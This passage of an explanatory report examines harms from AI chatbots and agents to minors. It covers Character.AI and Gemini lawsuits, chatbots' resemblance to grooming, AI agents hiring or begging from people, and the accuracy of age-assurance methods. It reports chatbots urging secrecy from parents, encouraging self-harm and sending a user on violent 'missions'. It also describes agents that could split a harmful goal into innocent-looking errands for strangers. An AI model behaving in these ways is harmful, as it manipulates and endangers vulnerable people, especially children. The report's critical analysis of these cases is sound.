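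The total of 669 depends heavily on what counted as harm. The emotional manipulation category includes advice to lie to parents, but also "mimicking human connection" and asking for more time together, so a character that said it had missed the child could add to that category's 173 instances. Excessive praise counted as grooming. One long role-play could supply dozens of instances. ParentsTogether Action does not give the total number of replies, so readers cannot calculate what share was harmful. It also reports no check on whether two people would have classified the same reply the same way.

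ParentsTogether Action wants Character.AI limited to adults, so it might have looked harder for harm than a neutral tester would. But it published the transcripts, so critics can see who raised each subject. The transcripts are good evidence that in 2025 the service let harmful replies reach accounts registered to minors. They don't show how often a real child would see such replies, because they come from 50 hours of deliberate probing.

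Other tests measure something closer to a chatbot's failure to refuse harmful requests, and someone who asks for dangerous information and gets it has not necessarily been urged to do anything. The Jed Foundation's *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help* describes one such test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. ChatGPT responded to more than half of 1,200 prompts with harmful content on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and drugs.

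### What families allege in Texas and Florida

Unlike the surveys and tests so far, court complaints describe what real children went on to do. But lawyers write complaints to win, and they choose which messages to quote. The claims in the following accounts are allegations unless otherwise noted.

In December 2024, two Texas mothers sued Character.AI and Google in federal court. One mother's autistic son, then 17, had started using the service at 15 without his parents' knowledge. According to the complaint, he stopped talking to his family, lost weight, and became violent when his parents tried to take his phone away. One character presented self-harm as a relief, and he then hurt himself. Characters also discouraged him from confiding in his parents and turned him against them. The other mother said the service had exposed her daughter, then 11, to sexualised content for two years.

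In the best-known message in the case, a character responded to the boy's complaint about limits on his screen time by saying it could understand why some children kill their parents. The message as quoted expresses sympathy with such killings but does not tell him to kill his parents, although news reports often described it that way and an angry teenager might not notice the difference. The boy did not kill anyone. The chatbot's influence on his violence is also hard to separate from the effect of the quarrel over his phone, since he was fighting his parents for access to the chatbot.

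Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. In a complaint filed that October, his mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he had spent months in a romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot character based on a television series. He withdrew from his friends, gave up basketball, and used his snack money to pay for a subscription. If her account is right, the chatbot influenced his spending and contributed to his isolation long before his death.

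Garcia also alleged that, in their last conversation, the character urged Sewell to "come home" to it. Her lawyers treat this as encouragement to die. A model continuing a love story could easily produce those words without any link to suicide. But a boy who thought of death as a way to join the character could take them literally. In an earlier exchange published by the *New York Times*, the same character had told him not to hurt himself. A friend who had said that would probably have remembered it and worried about what he meant in the last conversation.

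### Kentucky's lawsuit

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued on behalf of the state in January 2026. His *Complaint* names Character.AI's parent company and its two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026) reported that Coleman wanted the court to prohibit deceptive practices and award $2,000 per count. The state redacted many specific allegations in the first version of the complaint but refiled it unredacted on 7 October.

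The newly visible passages, reported in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026), describe chatbots that in 2025 urged users to harm themselves. One chatbot insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and recommended starvation. Another encouraged a user who was considering self-harm to go further. In March 2025, a user emailed Character.AI's help centre to report that a chatbot had become aggressive, mocked them as a mentally ill "kid" and told them to kill themselves.

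Two of these chatbots were openly cruel. The model was more likely continuing an aggressive character, or a quarrel that had built up in the conversation, than agreeing excessively with the user. Cruelty is easier to recognise than flattery, and the user who emailed the company recognised it, but that may not protect a teenager who already believes the insult.

Horwitz notes that the circumstances of these chats are unclear. The state alleges that at least some of the users were children but does not give every user's age. If investigators produced some of the chats themselves, those chats would have the same weaknesses as other simulated-minor tests. If real children had the conversations, a court could ask what they did afterwards.

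After the state unsealed the passages, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) described a failed attempt to reproduce the behaviour. The failure is weak evidence about how the chatbots behaved in 2025, because Character.AI had restricted open-ended chats for minors and added tools for responding to users in crisis before the attempt. One reporter's trial would also probably miss a reply that a chatbot rarely gives.

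### The companies' answers and the outcomes

Character.AI did not immediately respond to Horwitz's questions about the unsealed passages, but has said it prioritises its users' safety. A Google spokesman said Google had played no role in developing Character.AI's products. Google licensed Character.AI's technology in 2024 and rehired the company's two founders.

Both companies settled with Garcia in January 2026 and also settled the Texas case. The settlements did not decide whether the allegations were true. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reviewed court dockets up to 25 October 2026 and found that no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or injury. Neither the claim that a chatbot caused a particular teenager's act nor the companies' denial of it has therefore been upheld at trial.

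Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October, five days after Kentucky unsealed its allegations. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) noted the lawsuits from families whose teenagers had died or harmed themselves. In December, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it had chosen a buyer that intends to keep the service running. The sale includes 21 million user accounts. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that state regulators were objecting ahead of a court hearing that month.

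Lawsuits have also targeted chatbots other than companion services. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over ChatGPT's effects on children, seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

### Alexa and the penny challenge

A voice assistant can suggest something dangerous to a child without flattering her, pressuring her or pretending to be her friend. In December 2021, a 10-year-old American girl was doing physical challenges at home with her mother, Kristin Livdahl, and asked Amazon's Alexa for another. Alexa suggested the "penny challenge", a stunt with a coin and a live electrical socket that can cause a severe shock or a fire. Livdahl, who was in the room, shouted at it to stop, and her daughter said she was too clever to try it anyway.

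Alexa was not then built on a large language model like those behind today's chatbots. It had searched the web for a challenge and read out part of a page that warned against the stunt. Amazon said it had fixed the error as soon as it learned of it.

Alexa gave the girl a challenge because she had asked for one. Nobody was trying to influence her, and Alexa used no emotional pressure, so a detector trained to find guilt, flattery or false urgency would have found nothing wrong. The fix was to stop Alexa from offering that kind of content, whereas fixing a chatbot boyfriend that advises secrecy requires changing how the persona behaves. The girl's mother also heard the suggestion as it was made, a safeguard that a private chat lacks.

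### Chatbots and the stages of grooming

ParentsTogether Action and some of the families' lawyers compare chatbots to human groomers. To test that comparison, the table below lists stages from the models of human grooming beside what chatbots have done. "Observed" means testers recorded the behavior, and "alleged" means it comes from a court complaint. "Not found" means none of the survey, tests or complaints discussed here provides a clear example.

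| Stage of human grooming | Chatbot conduct | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a vulnerable child | Replied to whoever opened a chat | Selection not found |
| Making friends | Offered friendship and promised always to be there | Observed |
| Learning about the child's life | Asked for personal information that made users uncomfortable | Reported by 32.3% of users |
| Assessing the risk of discovery | Advised the child to hide things from parents, without first checking who was monitoring the chat | Secrecy observed, checking not found |
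| Isolating the child | Called the relationship special and ran down friends; turned a boy against his parents | Observed; alleged in Texas |
| Testing what the child will agree to | Asked for a promise of secrecy before revealing a feeling or a plan | Observed in role-play |
| Introducing sexual talk | Flirted and began sexual scenes with accounts registered to minors | Observed; alleged in Florida |
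| Arranging a meeting | Made plans to meet inside the story | Real meeting not found |
| Keeping the child silent and available | Sent messages urging the child to return; no blackmail with images or secrets | Messages observed, blackmail not found |

Most stages of grooming have some counterpart in chatbots' conversations with minors. This is unsurprising, because language models learn from human writing, including many stories about forbidden love, and a chatbot playing a lover in such a story will ask for secrecy as those characters do. The resemblance is useful to parents, since the warning signs of grooming deserve attention whether they come from a person or a program, but it is much less useful for predicting what happens next.

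Unlike a human groomer, who keeps wanting something from the child, the characters in the test had no steady goal. The "18-year-old" boyfriend told a 14-year-old that they were only a year apart. The stepsister forgot that she was an adult until the tester reminded her, then promptly agreed to buy alcohol. The homework character refused on principle to supply alcohol for a party but soon afterwards was discussing cannabis sweets. A moderator who sees a man asking a child about her parents' working hours can guess what he intends, but a chatbot's next step depends largely on what the user types.

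Human offenders also fear getting caught, which is why they ask about supervision and move children to private channels. One character copied this tactic to no purpose, pressing a 12-year-old to move to a private chat after a filter had blocked its message, although their chat was already private. A chatbot has no motive to delete the conversation or behave better when an adult is watching. The record often survives, and it may be the best way for a worried parent to find out what happened.

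An adult leads the conversation in grooming, but in role-play the user writes half of the story and may push it further than the chatbot would have gone alone, as the testers did. A 13-year-old who proposes something dangerous still needs the chatbot to refuse. Some teenagers know they are experimenting with fiction. Others will feel too ashamed to tell anyone because they can scroll up and see that the idea was theirs. An adult who treats the child's part in the story as consent will make that shame worse.

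The company behind the character does have a steady goal: to keep people using its product. When the testers stopped replying, many characters sent notifications asking where they were, and some sent emails. These messages are the closest parallel to a groomer keeping a child available. The company can simply switch them off, though it can't as easily control the course of a story.

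## AI systems that send people on tasks

An AI agent, unlike the characters in those tests, can send messages and spend money itself, but it cannot sign for a parcel or show a face on a video call. Many websites also require a phone number or an identity document to open an account. An agent whose goal depends on one of these steps has to find a person to complete it.

An AI agent can offer a person payment for a task, or it can ask and rely on the person's kindness or pity. A chatbot can also make the task part of a story, so the person acts for reasons that exist only in the conversation. Nearly all the evidence about these methods concerns adults.

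### A marketplace for hiring people

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes how an agent searches for workers, books one and pays from its own digital wallet. Most jobs are physical tasks that software cannot do, such as collecting packages, attending meetings and taking photographs. People can also post jobs. The site holds the payment until the requester approves proof that the worker has finished. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

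*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 tasks publicly listed there on 20 February. Of these, 99 were posted through channels built for software rather than through the ordinary website. This does not prove that an AI system decided to post them, because a person can write a short program that does the same. The number of automated posts could also be higher, since software can operate a website through a browser. Some posts do look automated. One account posted 20 tasks a median of 28 seconds apart, and some listings gave workers an address for sending results that works only on the poster's own computer.

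Workers had no reliable way to tell whether a human was hiring them. The poster was listed as human in the site's data for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 from the software channels.

The two researchers separately judged whether each task raised a security concern. They disagreed about 24 tasks and settled those by discussion, then sorted the tasks that raised a concern into six classes.

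| Class of abuse | Tasks | Median price per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Account and credential fraud | 8 | $13 |
| Posing as someone else | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 |
| Getting past login security | 1 | $60 |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | $4 |

Most of the abusive tasks fell into classes with median prices of $13 or less. In their summary, Mehta and Deshkumar give a median price of $25 per worker for such abuse, but that is the median for all priced tasks on the site.

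"Abuse" is a strong word for some of these tasks. Seven of the 12 reconnaissance tasks were phone calls to a public library, and one such call was only to find out the opening hours. Another task was to take a photograph of a glacier with its location attached. A teenager could do either without any sense of wrongdoing. But the same class includes finding a named individual in San Francisco and approaching them in person.

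Mehta and Deshkumar also tested seven simple screening rules, none of which concerned age. The rules looked for things like suspicious keywords or a low price offered to very many workers. They flagged 52 tasks, of which the researchers had judged 51 worrying and one harmless. The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the tasks and tested them on those same tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how well the rules would catch new ones. The figures are also not quite consistent, because the six classes contain only 35 tasks, which leaves at least 16 of the 51 worrying tasks without a class.

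A listing is also weaker evidence than a completed job. Requesters had marked 37 tasks as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker hired. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes efforts that earned nothing. One of the researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but was neither accepted nor paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some requesters collect the work during the application and never pay. If so, a marketplace that checks identity only when it pays out may learn a worker's age after the work is done, or never.

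### What marketplaces ask about age

Several smaller marketplaces set a minimum age but rely mostly on workers' own statements that they meet it. patxin, which supplies human judgment on short tasks through a software interface, has workers confirm that they are at least 18. KlawWorker, where AI agents post the jobs, requires workers to be 18 or the age of majority where they live, but checks only an email address for its lowest tier. Older sites did much the same. Amazon Mechanical Turk users declared under its *Participation Agreement* that they were at least 18. Amazon closed the site on 30 September 2026, according to *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*.

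CarbonSkills, a small marketplace still in testing, goes further by requiring users to be at least 18 and workers to pass an identity check by Stripe, a payments company, before they can receive money. The identity check is a real obstacle for a child who wants to be paid, but it comes after the task.

RentAHuman's home page invites requesters to check "profile verification" before choosing a worker, but gives no minimum age. The site turns some people away at registration. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer who signed up from Iran describes being told that paid tasks were not available there. This shows that the site can filter people before they start work, but not that it can filter them by age, which is much harder to detect than country.

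Terac's *Opportunity Policy* (2026) focuses on the tasks themselves. Terac, which serves both organisations and AI agents, bans child exploitation and violations of child labour law. Its software checks each task before launch and whenever the requester changes it, and blocks the task if the check cannot be completed. This should stop listings that openly seek children for something harmful, but it is less likely to stop a 14-year-old from answering a listing that doesn't mention age.

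### Agents that beg

Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* that Futurism, a technology news site, received more than a dozen emails from AI agents in six weeks. The agents identified themselves as AI in the subject lines. Many offered to write articles for a fee, and others offered fact-checking or a chance to name a street. One, called Yun, wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20, and that finding work was a matter of survival because every action used up its budget of tokens, the units of text in which companies measure AI use.

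According to Tangermann's headline, the agents sometimes pretend to be children. Yun fits that description only loosely. Its profile picture appears to be an AI-generated image of a preteen child, but its email did not claim that a real child was in trouble. The picture could still make a reader feel sorry for Yun, even if the reader is not deceived.

The agents said they came from a company called iLands. It describes itself as a "user-generated agent network", which suggests that customers create the agents and iLands runs them. A customer may have chosen Yun's name and picture, while the shrinking budget looks more like part of the company's design. Whoever controls the budget could refill it at any time, so people built the emergency into the system.

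There is little evidence that the begging works. Yun reported no orders in 26 days, and in Google DeepMind's experiments adults who encountered appeals to guilt were less likely to move toward the model's position. Children might respond differently. Some of the teenagers who felt guilty about leaving a companion chatbot knew that it was artificial, so an "AI agent" label may not protect children from these appeals.

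### The Gavalas complaint

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, was going through a divorce when he began using Google's Gemini chatbot in August 2025. He died by suicide on 2 October. In March 2026 his father filed the first wrongful death suit over Gemini. The suit describes the closest alleged case of a chatbot assigning real-world missions for the sake of its own persona. Details of the conversations below come from the complaint unless otherwise noted.

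Gavalas first talked to Gemini about ordinary subjects such as video games and shopping. After he switched to its voice feature, the chatbot took on a persona he never requested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026). It called him its husband, and by late September it was giving him missions to "liberate" it. Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* describes the first, a 90-minute drive to a storage centre near Miami's airport to intercept a humanoid robot that would serve as the chatbot's body. Gavalas went there armed with knives and prepared to cause a violent crash, but the truck he expected did not arrive. A second trip also failed, and the chatbot then encouraged him to kill himself so they could be together.

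No one outside the story stood to gain from these trips. The chatbot told Gavalas that each assignment was part of a larger campaign, which would have made it easier to see a failed mission as a setback than as proof that the story was false. It also used real companies and locations. The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit*, which draws on the complaint and on transcripts seen by the *Wall Street Journal*, also mentions actual addresses. A child can act on a role-play that names a real street and a time, unlike a pirate character's invitation to live on his ship, so a parent reading a chat log can look for those details.

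Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says Gemini told Gavalas it was AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times, but concedes that "AI models are not perfect". A company representative described the conversation as fantasy role-play, but the complaint quotes Gemini answering "No" when Gavalas asked whether it was. Google's account and the complaint could both be accurate, because a model can give a helpline number in one reply and return to the story in the next.

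The complaint also says that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content without restricting it. The family's lawyer said it was unclear whether the most alarming conversations ever reached human reviewers (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*). Because the complaint does not include full transcripts, readers cannot tell how much of the plot Gavalas supplied himself.

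Google asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026. MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) reports Google's main argument that the complaint is really about what the chatbot wrote, and that applying product liability law, which courts developed for physical goods, to ideas raises free speech problems. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) adds that Google disputes the claims under California's unfair competition law. The allegations remained unproven when Moen reviewed court dockets in late October.

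Gavalas could drive and paid $250 a month for the premium version, so a 14-year-old could not easily have done what he did. But a mission can be close to home. The teenagers near Kharkiv who photographed air defences for Russian intelligence thought they were playing a quest. They had human organisers, but an AI persona would need only a story that the young person already enjoyed.

### Splitting a task into harmless-looking pieces

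According to his father, Gavalas knew that his errand was violent, but a hired worker may know far less about theirs. The lawyer writing for JURIST describes how an AI agent could divide a harmful goal into small errands and give each one to a different stranger. To gather information about someone, for instance, an agent might ask each worker for a single ordinary observation. Only the agent and the person who instructed it would have access to the whole plan.

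People who arrange contract violence already divide the work among strangers. Software makes this faster, because an AI agent can write hundreds of listings in the time a person takes to write an email. An agent with a broad goal could also produce an unlawful instruction that its owner never wrote or expected. The lawyer describes this as a realistic possibility but cites no actual case.

Screening would probably miss several strangers collecting facts about the same person, because a marketplace would have to compare tasks to notice this. Mehta and Deshkumar's rules applied to one task at a time, and Terac describes its checks the same way.

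Splitting a task among several people also makes it more likely that one of them is a minor. If 2% of the people who answer such requests were under 18 (a figure invented for illustration), an agent that hired one person would have a 2% chance of hiring a minor. If it hired 30 people separately, the chance that at least one was a minor would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. An agent could therefore end up using a child even though nobody had looked for one.

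### Would an agent recruit a minor?

None of these accounts describes an AI agent recruiting a minor, but such a case would be hard to recognise. Mehta and Deshkumar had no data on workers' ages. A 15-year-old who took a job from an agent might believe that a person had hired him, and the agent's owner might never learn his age.

Money could draw teenagers in, since $10 for a photograph is worth more to most 13-year-olds than to most adults. Collecting it may be harder. At launch RentAHuman paid in stablecoins, cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. By July the JURIST lawyer found that payments ran through ordinary cards and bank transfers. Banks generally know how old their customers are, although a child can borrow a parent's account. The promise of payment can also be enough, as gangs that never pay their young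 recruits have shown.

On a marketplace, however, an agent seldom needs a child, because many people apply for each job. The typical task in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample had 29 applications. Swedish gangs sought out children under 15 because the law could not punish them. An agent would probably have such a motive only if its instructions gave it one, and the police could then look for the person who gave those instructions.

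Accidentally hiring a minor seems more likely, particularly outside the marketplaces. If an agent asked for help in a local group chat, no one would have to state their age or have a bank account, and a 13-year-old might run the errand for fun, with neither side knowing who the other is.

The agent's owner could prevent some of this. ClawHub's *Rentahuman*, a security audit of software that connects agents to the marketplace, found that the software gives agents broad powers over payments and real-world work. The audit recommends that users approve each step before an agent posts a task, messages or hires anyone, or releases money. This gives the owner a chance to ask how old the worker is, though an owner who sees only a request to photograph a shelf may not think to do so.

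## Finding out whether a user is a minor

Chatbot companies have more reason than an AI agent's owner to ask people's ages, because they can give minors extra protection only if they know who the minors are. *Age assurance* means any method of establishing a person's age or age range. Methods range from ticking a box to checking a passport, and the more reliable ones usually require more personal information.

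### How each method works

In *self-declaration*, the user types a date of birth or ticks a box, and the service accepts the answer. The service collects almost no information about the user but can't tell a true answer from a false one. The invented 12-year-old in ParentsTogether Action's test got onto Character.AI this way.

In a *document check*, the user photographs a passport, driving licence or other official ID. The user often has to take a selfie as well, so that software can compare the two faces. The service receives the user's date of birth, or only confirmation that the user is over a certain age. This is the most exact method because the date comes from an official record. It can still fail if the software misreads the document or wrongly rejects the selfie, and people without a document, including many teenagers, can't use it.

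*Facial age estimation* uses a picture of the user's face instead of a document. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), which reports a trial for the Australian government, describes four steps. The user takes a live picture, and a model trained on faces of known age analyses features such as skin texture and bone structure. The service then receives an estimated age or a plain yes or no, and the software deletes the picture. The method makes errors because people of the same age look different, and poor lighting makes it less accurate. One company in the trial analysed hand movements instead of faces, but its software could only classify people as children or adults.

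*Inference* estimates whether a user is under 18 from what a service already knows about them. A chatbot company can feed a model the topics someone raises, the hours they are active and the age of their account. The user doesn't have to do anything, and the estimate can change as evidence accumulates. The model might misclassify a primary school teacher who asks about fractions every afternoon as a child, or a 15-year-old who asks about tax as an adult.

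A phone or app store can also pass an age range to each app, based on the age someone entered when setting up the device or account. This *device signal* spares families from repeating the check for every app, but one wrong entry affects every app, and on a shared tablet the signal may give the parent's age range rather than the child's. With *parental confirmation*, an adult states the child's age or approves the account. The service has to verify that the adult is the parent, and children whose parents are absent or uninterested may have nobody to provide confirmation.

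Companies often combine these methods. For instance, they might estimate everyone's age from a selfie and ask for a document only when the estimate is close to the legal limit.

### What the Australian trial measured

The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British testing company, collected about 28,000 facial age estimates, mostly from school pupils. The best systems missed a person's true age by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average. Errors of that size matter because a service usually needs to know whether someone has reached a particular age. The table shows how often six companies' systems let people through an age check meant for those aged 16 and over.

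| True age | Passed as 16 or over |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% |
| 13 | 38% |
| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 16 | 86% |
| 17 | 91% |
| 18 | 98% |

These results make the technology look better than it is, because the testers left out two companies whose systems performed consistently badly at this age gate. The report also gives inconsistent figures for the share of 16-year-olds the systems wrongly refused, with 8.5% in the text and 13.9% in the table.

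The systems also tended to guess too high. If they had been as likely to guess too low, fewer than half of the 15-year-olds would have passed, but even most 14-year-olds did, which suggests that the systems typically judged them to be about two years older than they were. At a gate for those aged 13 and over, 63% of 12-year-olds also passed. This bias matters more for child protection than the size of the average error, because it leads the systems to classify children as adults.

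The Age Check Certification Scheme nevertheless concluded that age estimation works, and argued that it is a mistake to expect the technology to enforce an exact age. It said a service should treat estimates close to the limit as uncertain and check those users' ages another way. It found that a service with a limit of 16 has to require an estimated age of 19 or 20 to make wrongly admitting younger children rare. This is a fair defence of the technology, but it doesn't justify using it without such a margin.

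Estimates were less accurate for younger children, with an average error of 3.2 years for those aged 10 to 12, compared with about 2.2 years for 16- and 17-year-olds. This is partly because developers have too few photographs of children with reliable ages attached, since they need a parent's consent to collect them. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026) also treats access to training and testing data as the main problem for age estimation.

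The average error was also 18% larger for people with the darkest skin (3.01 years) than for those with the lightest (2.55 years). The testers called this acceptable under the "four-fifths rule", an American guideline for spotting discrimination in employment, which they took to allow a gap of up to 20%. But the average error doesn't distinguish between overestimating and underestimating age. Darker-skinned children could pass as adults more often, or darker-skinned adults could fail more often, and these are different harms. Elsewhere in their report, the testers mention more wrongful passes among people with darker skin.

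The *Guardian* analysed the trial's data and disputed its reassuring conclusion. The newspaper found the software less accurate for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. The testers had reported no significant disadvantage for Indigenous Australians, but admitted they had tested too few to be sure. Their summary says some systems were less accurate for women and girls near the age limits, but it gives no figures, and a later chapter describes the results by gender as acceptable.

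### The American benchmark

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing evaluation of age-estimation software, testing what developers submit on photographs of people of known age. In 2014, the best software it tested was wrong by 4.3 years on average. In a new evaluation in 2024, software from six developers had average errors of 2.5 to 5.2 years in the category meant for child safety online, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*.

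Another NIST test is based on Challenge 25, a practice in British shops where staff ask alcohol buyers for identification if they look younger than 25, although the legal age is 18. A false positive in this test is an underage person whom the software judges to be at least 25. In 2024, false positive rates ranged from 4.7% to 35.3%. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports a later round of results in which the best software had a rate of 1.7%, give or take one percentage point.

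NIST also reports errors separately by sex and region of origin. One developer, Innovatrics, had low average errors for men from East Asia, South East Asia and Eastern Europe in the same round, but had only just brought its errors for East African men and women below 3.5 years. A company choosing software for a worldwide chatbot would need these figures, because a good overall average can hide a poor result for one group.

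### Choosing a pass mark

A Challenge 25 rule works by setting the pass mark well above the legal age, and a simple calculation shows what that costs. Suppose that a system's errors follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), that they average out to zero, and that their standard deviation is 3.5 years. About two-thirds of estimates then fall within 3.5 years of the truth. The chance that someone passes is

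1 − Φ((pass mark − true age) ÷ 3.5),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For a 16-year-old at a gate set at 18, z is 2 ÷ 3.5, or 0.57, and the chance of passing is about 28%. With a pass mark of 25, z rises to 2.57 and the chance falls to about 0.5%.

| Pass mark (estimated age) | 16-year-olds who pass | 17-year-olds who pass | 20-year-olds sent to a further check | 30-year-olds sent to a further check |
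|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 28% | 39% | 28% | under 0.1% |
| 21 | 8% | 13% | 61% | 0.5% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 1% | 92% | 8% |

At the strictest setting, nearly every 20-year-old fails the selfie check and has to prove their age some other way, usually with a document. For most young adults, a selfie check with a high pass mark therefore just adds a step before the document check. Better software would wrongly pass fewer minors and wrongly fail fewer adults, but with any given software, a company can reduce one error only by increasing the other.

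Real systems may do worse than this example, which assumes that guesses are too low as often as they are too high. Its standard deviation of 3.5 years corresponds to an average error of about 2.8 years, close to what the Australian testers measured. But if the software typically overestimated a teenager's age by a year and a half, 44% of 16-year-olds would pass a threshold of 18, and 1.6% would pass one of 25.

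Companies tend to advertise only their average error. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Measurement of age assurance technologies* calls this inadequate and recommends publishing the standard deviation too. Both numbers can be low even when a system is biased. A system that always guessed exactly two years too high would have an average error of two years and a standard deviation of zero, but it would pass every 16-year-old as an adult. Pass rates for each year of age, like those in the Australian table, are more useful to a parent or regulator than either number.

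### How chatbot companies do it

OpenAI mainly infers whether a user is a minor. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced in January that a model would estimate whether each ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18, using the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day when it is active and patterns of use. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics a user discusses. OpenAI says it applies the more protective settings when it is unsure. Since August 2026, those settings have taken the form of a separate teenage version. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reported that users get this version automatically if they give an age of 13 to 17 or if the model estimates that they are under 18.

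OpenAI's announcement gave no error rate, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the system had classified minors as adults in about 12% of cases. The Decoder, summarising that report, put the number of underage users at about 100 million a week. At that error rate, about 12 million of them would get the adult version. The system may have improved since then.

A miss rate of 12% is also hard to judge without knowing how many adults the system mistakes for minors, because a system could reach a miss rate of zero by flagging every user. ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users. If 100 million of them are minors, a system that catches 88% of minors correctly flags 88 million accounts. If it also flagged 5% of the 900 million adults (an invented figure), that would add 45 million, and a third of the accounts in the teenage version would belong to adults. Because adults far outnumber minors,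 even a small error rate among adults produces many complaints.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from adults about being taken for teenagers and then having to give more personal details to correct the mistake. They can take a live selfie or photograph an identity document through Persona, an outside company, which tells OpenAI their date of birth or an age estimate. They can also do nothing and keep using the restricted version, so the error is far less disruptive than a locked account would be.

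Child-safety groups worry more about the opposite error, treating a minor as an adult. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version over many days, even after testers told ChatGPT that they were 13 and it acknowledged this. The test is an imperfect measure of age inference because the testers were adults, and if they worked office hours and typed like adults, the model may have inferred their age correctly. That does not explain why stating their age made no difference. A company could apply the safer settings after such a statement until the user proves otherwise, which would cost little and require no photograph.

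When Character.AI restricted open-ended chat for minors in late 2025, it said it would combine its own age model with outside services, including Persona. Social media companies that offer chatbots inside their apps had begun using facial age estimation earlier. The Australian testers describe Meta using it when someone tries to change their date of birth, and Snap using it when someone opens an account or tries to reach age-sensitive features. Meta's approach spares most users a check, but it misses children who entered the wrong date of birth at first and never try to change it.

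All of these checks apply to account holders, so they do not help a child without an account whom an AI agent contacts through a group chat.

### What happened when Australia required checks

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required certain social media platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The requirement doesn't cover ordinary chatbots, but its results are the best available indication of what happens to young users when a government makes age checks compulsory.

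Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and more than 300,000 others by early March, according to *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a report by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The number of children affected must be smaller, because one child can have several accounts, including some he or she no longer uses.

eSafety surveyed 898 parents in January and February and found that the share who said their child had an account had fallen from 49.7% to 31.3%. But among parents whose children had used Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok before the law, 64% to 69% said the child still had the account on that platform. For YouTube, the share was 48.5%.

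Children themselves reported a smaller change. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before or as the law took effect and again about three months later. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, and the share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks, with or without their own account, fell from 85.9% to 81.5%. Parents' reports may be less reliable than children's, because among children who used social media, the share whose parents did not know rose from 23% to 33% over the same period.

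The law may have had somewhat more effect than these figures suggest, because the study had no comparison group and account ownership normally rises as children get older. Still, it did not remove most children from the restricted platforms. About 13% of those surveyed had lost or given up all their restricted accounts, while 37% had one both before and after the law.

Children who still had an account could give more than one reason for keeping it. Half said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age, 37% said their account already listed them as 16 or over, and 18% said an age check had got their age wrong. About 11% said a parent had helped them keep the account, which is a problem for any method that depends on parents to confirm ages. Platforms failed mainly by not running the checks, so these results are weak evidence about how well thorough checking would work.

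AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports a commercial survey from June in which only 31% of children had ever had their face scanned to check their age, and close to half of those said they had passed as older than 16. That pass rate is roughly what we would expect from the Australian trial's results for a group of 13- and 14-year-olds. Regulators could therefore expect many children to remain on the platforms even if every platform scanned every face, unless the platforms also set the pass mark well above 16.

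### Privacy, exclusion and displacement

Checking for children means checking adults too, and privacy advocates object that this creates a store of face images and identity documents. Biometric Update's *Private effective age verification is possible* quotes an interim finding by the Australian testers that some companies were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age, although nobody had shown a need to keep such records.

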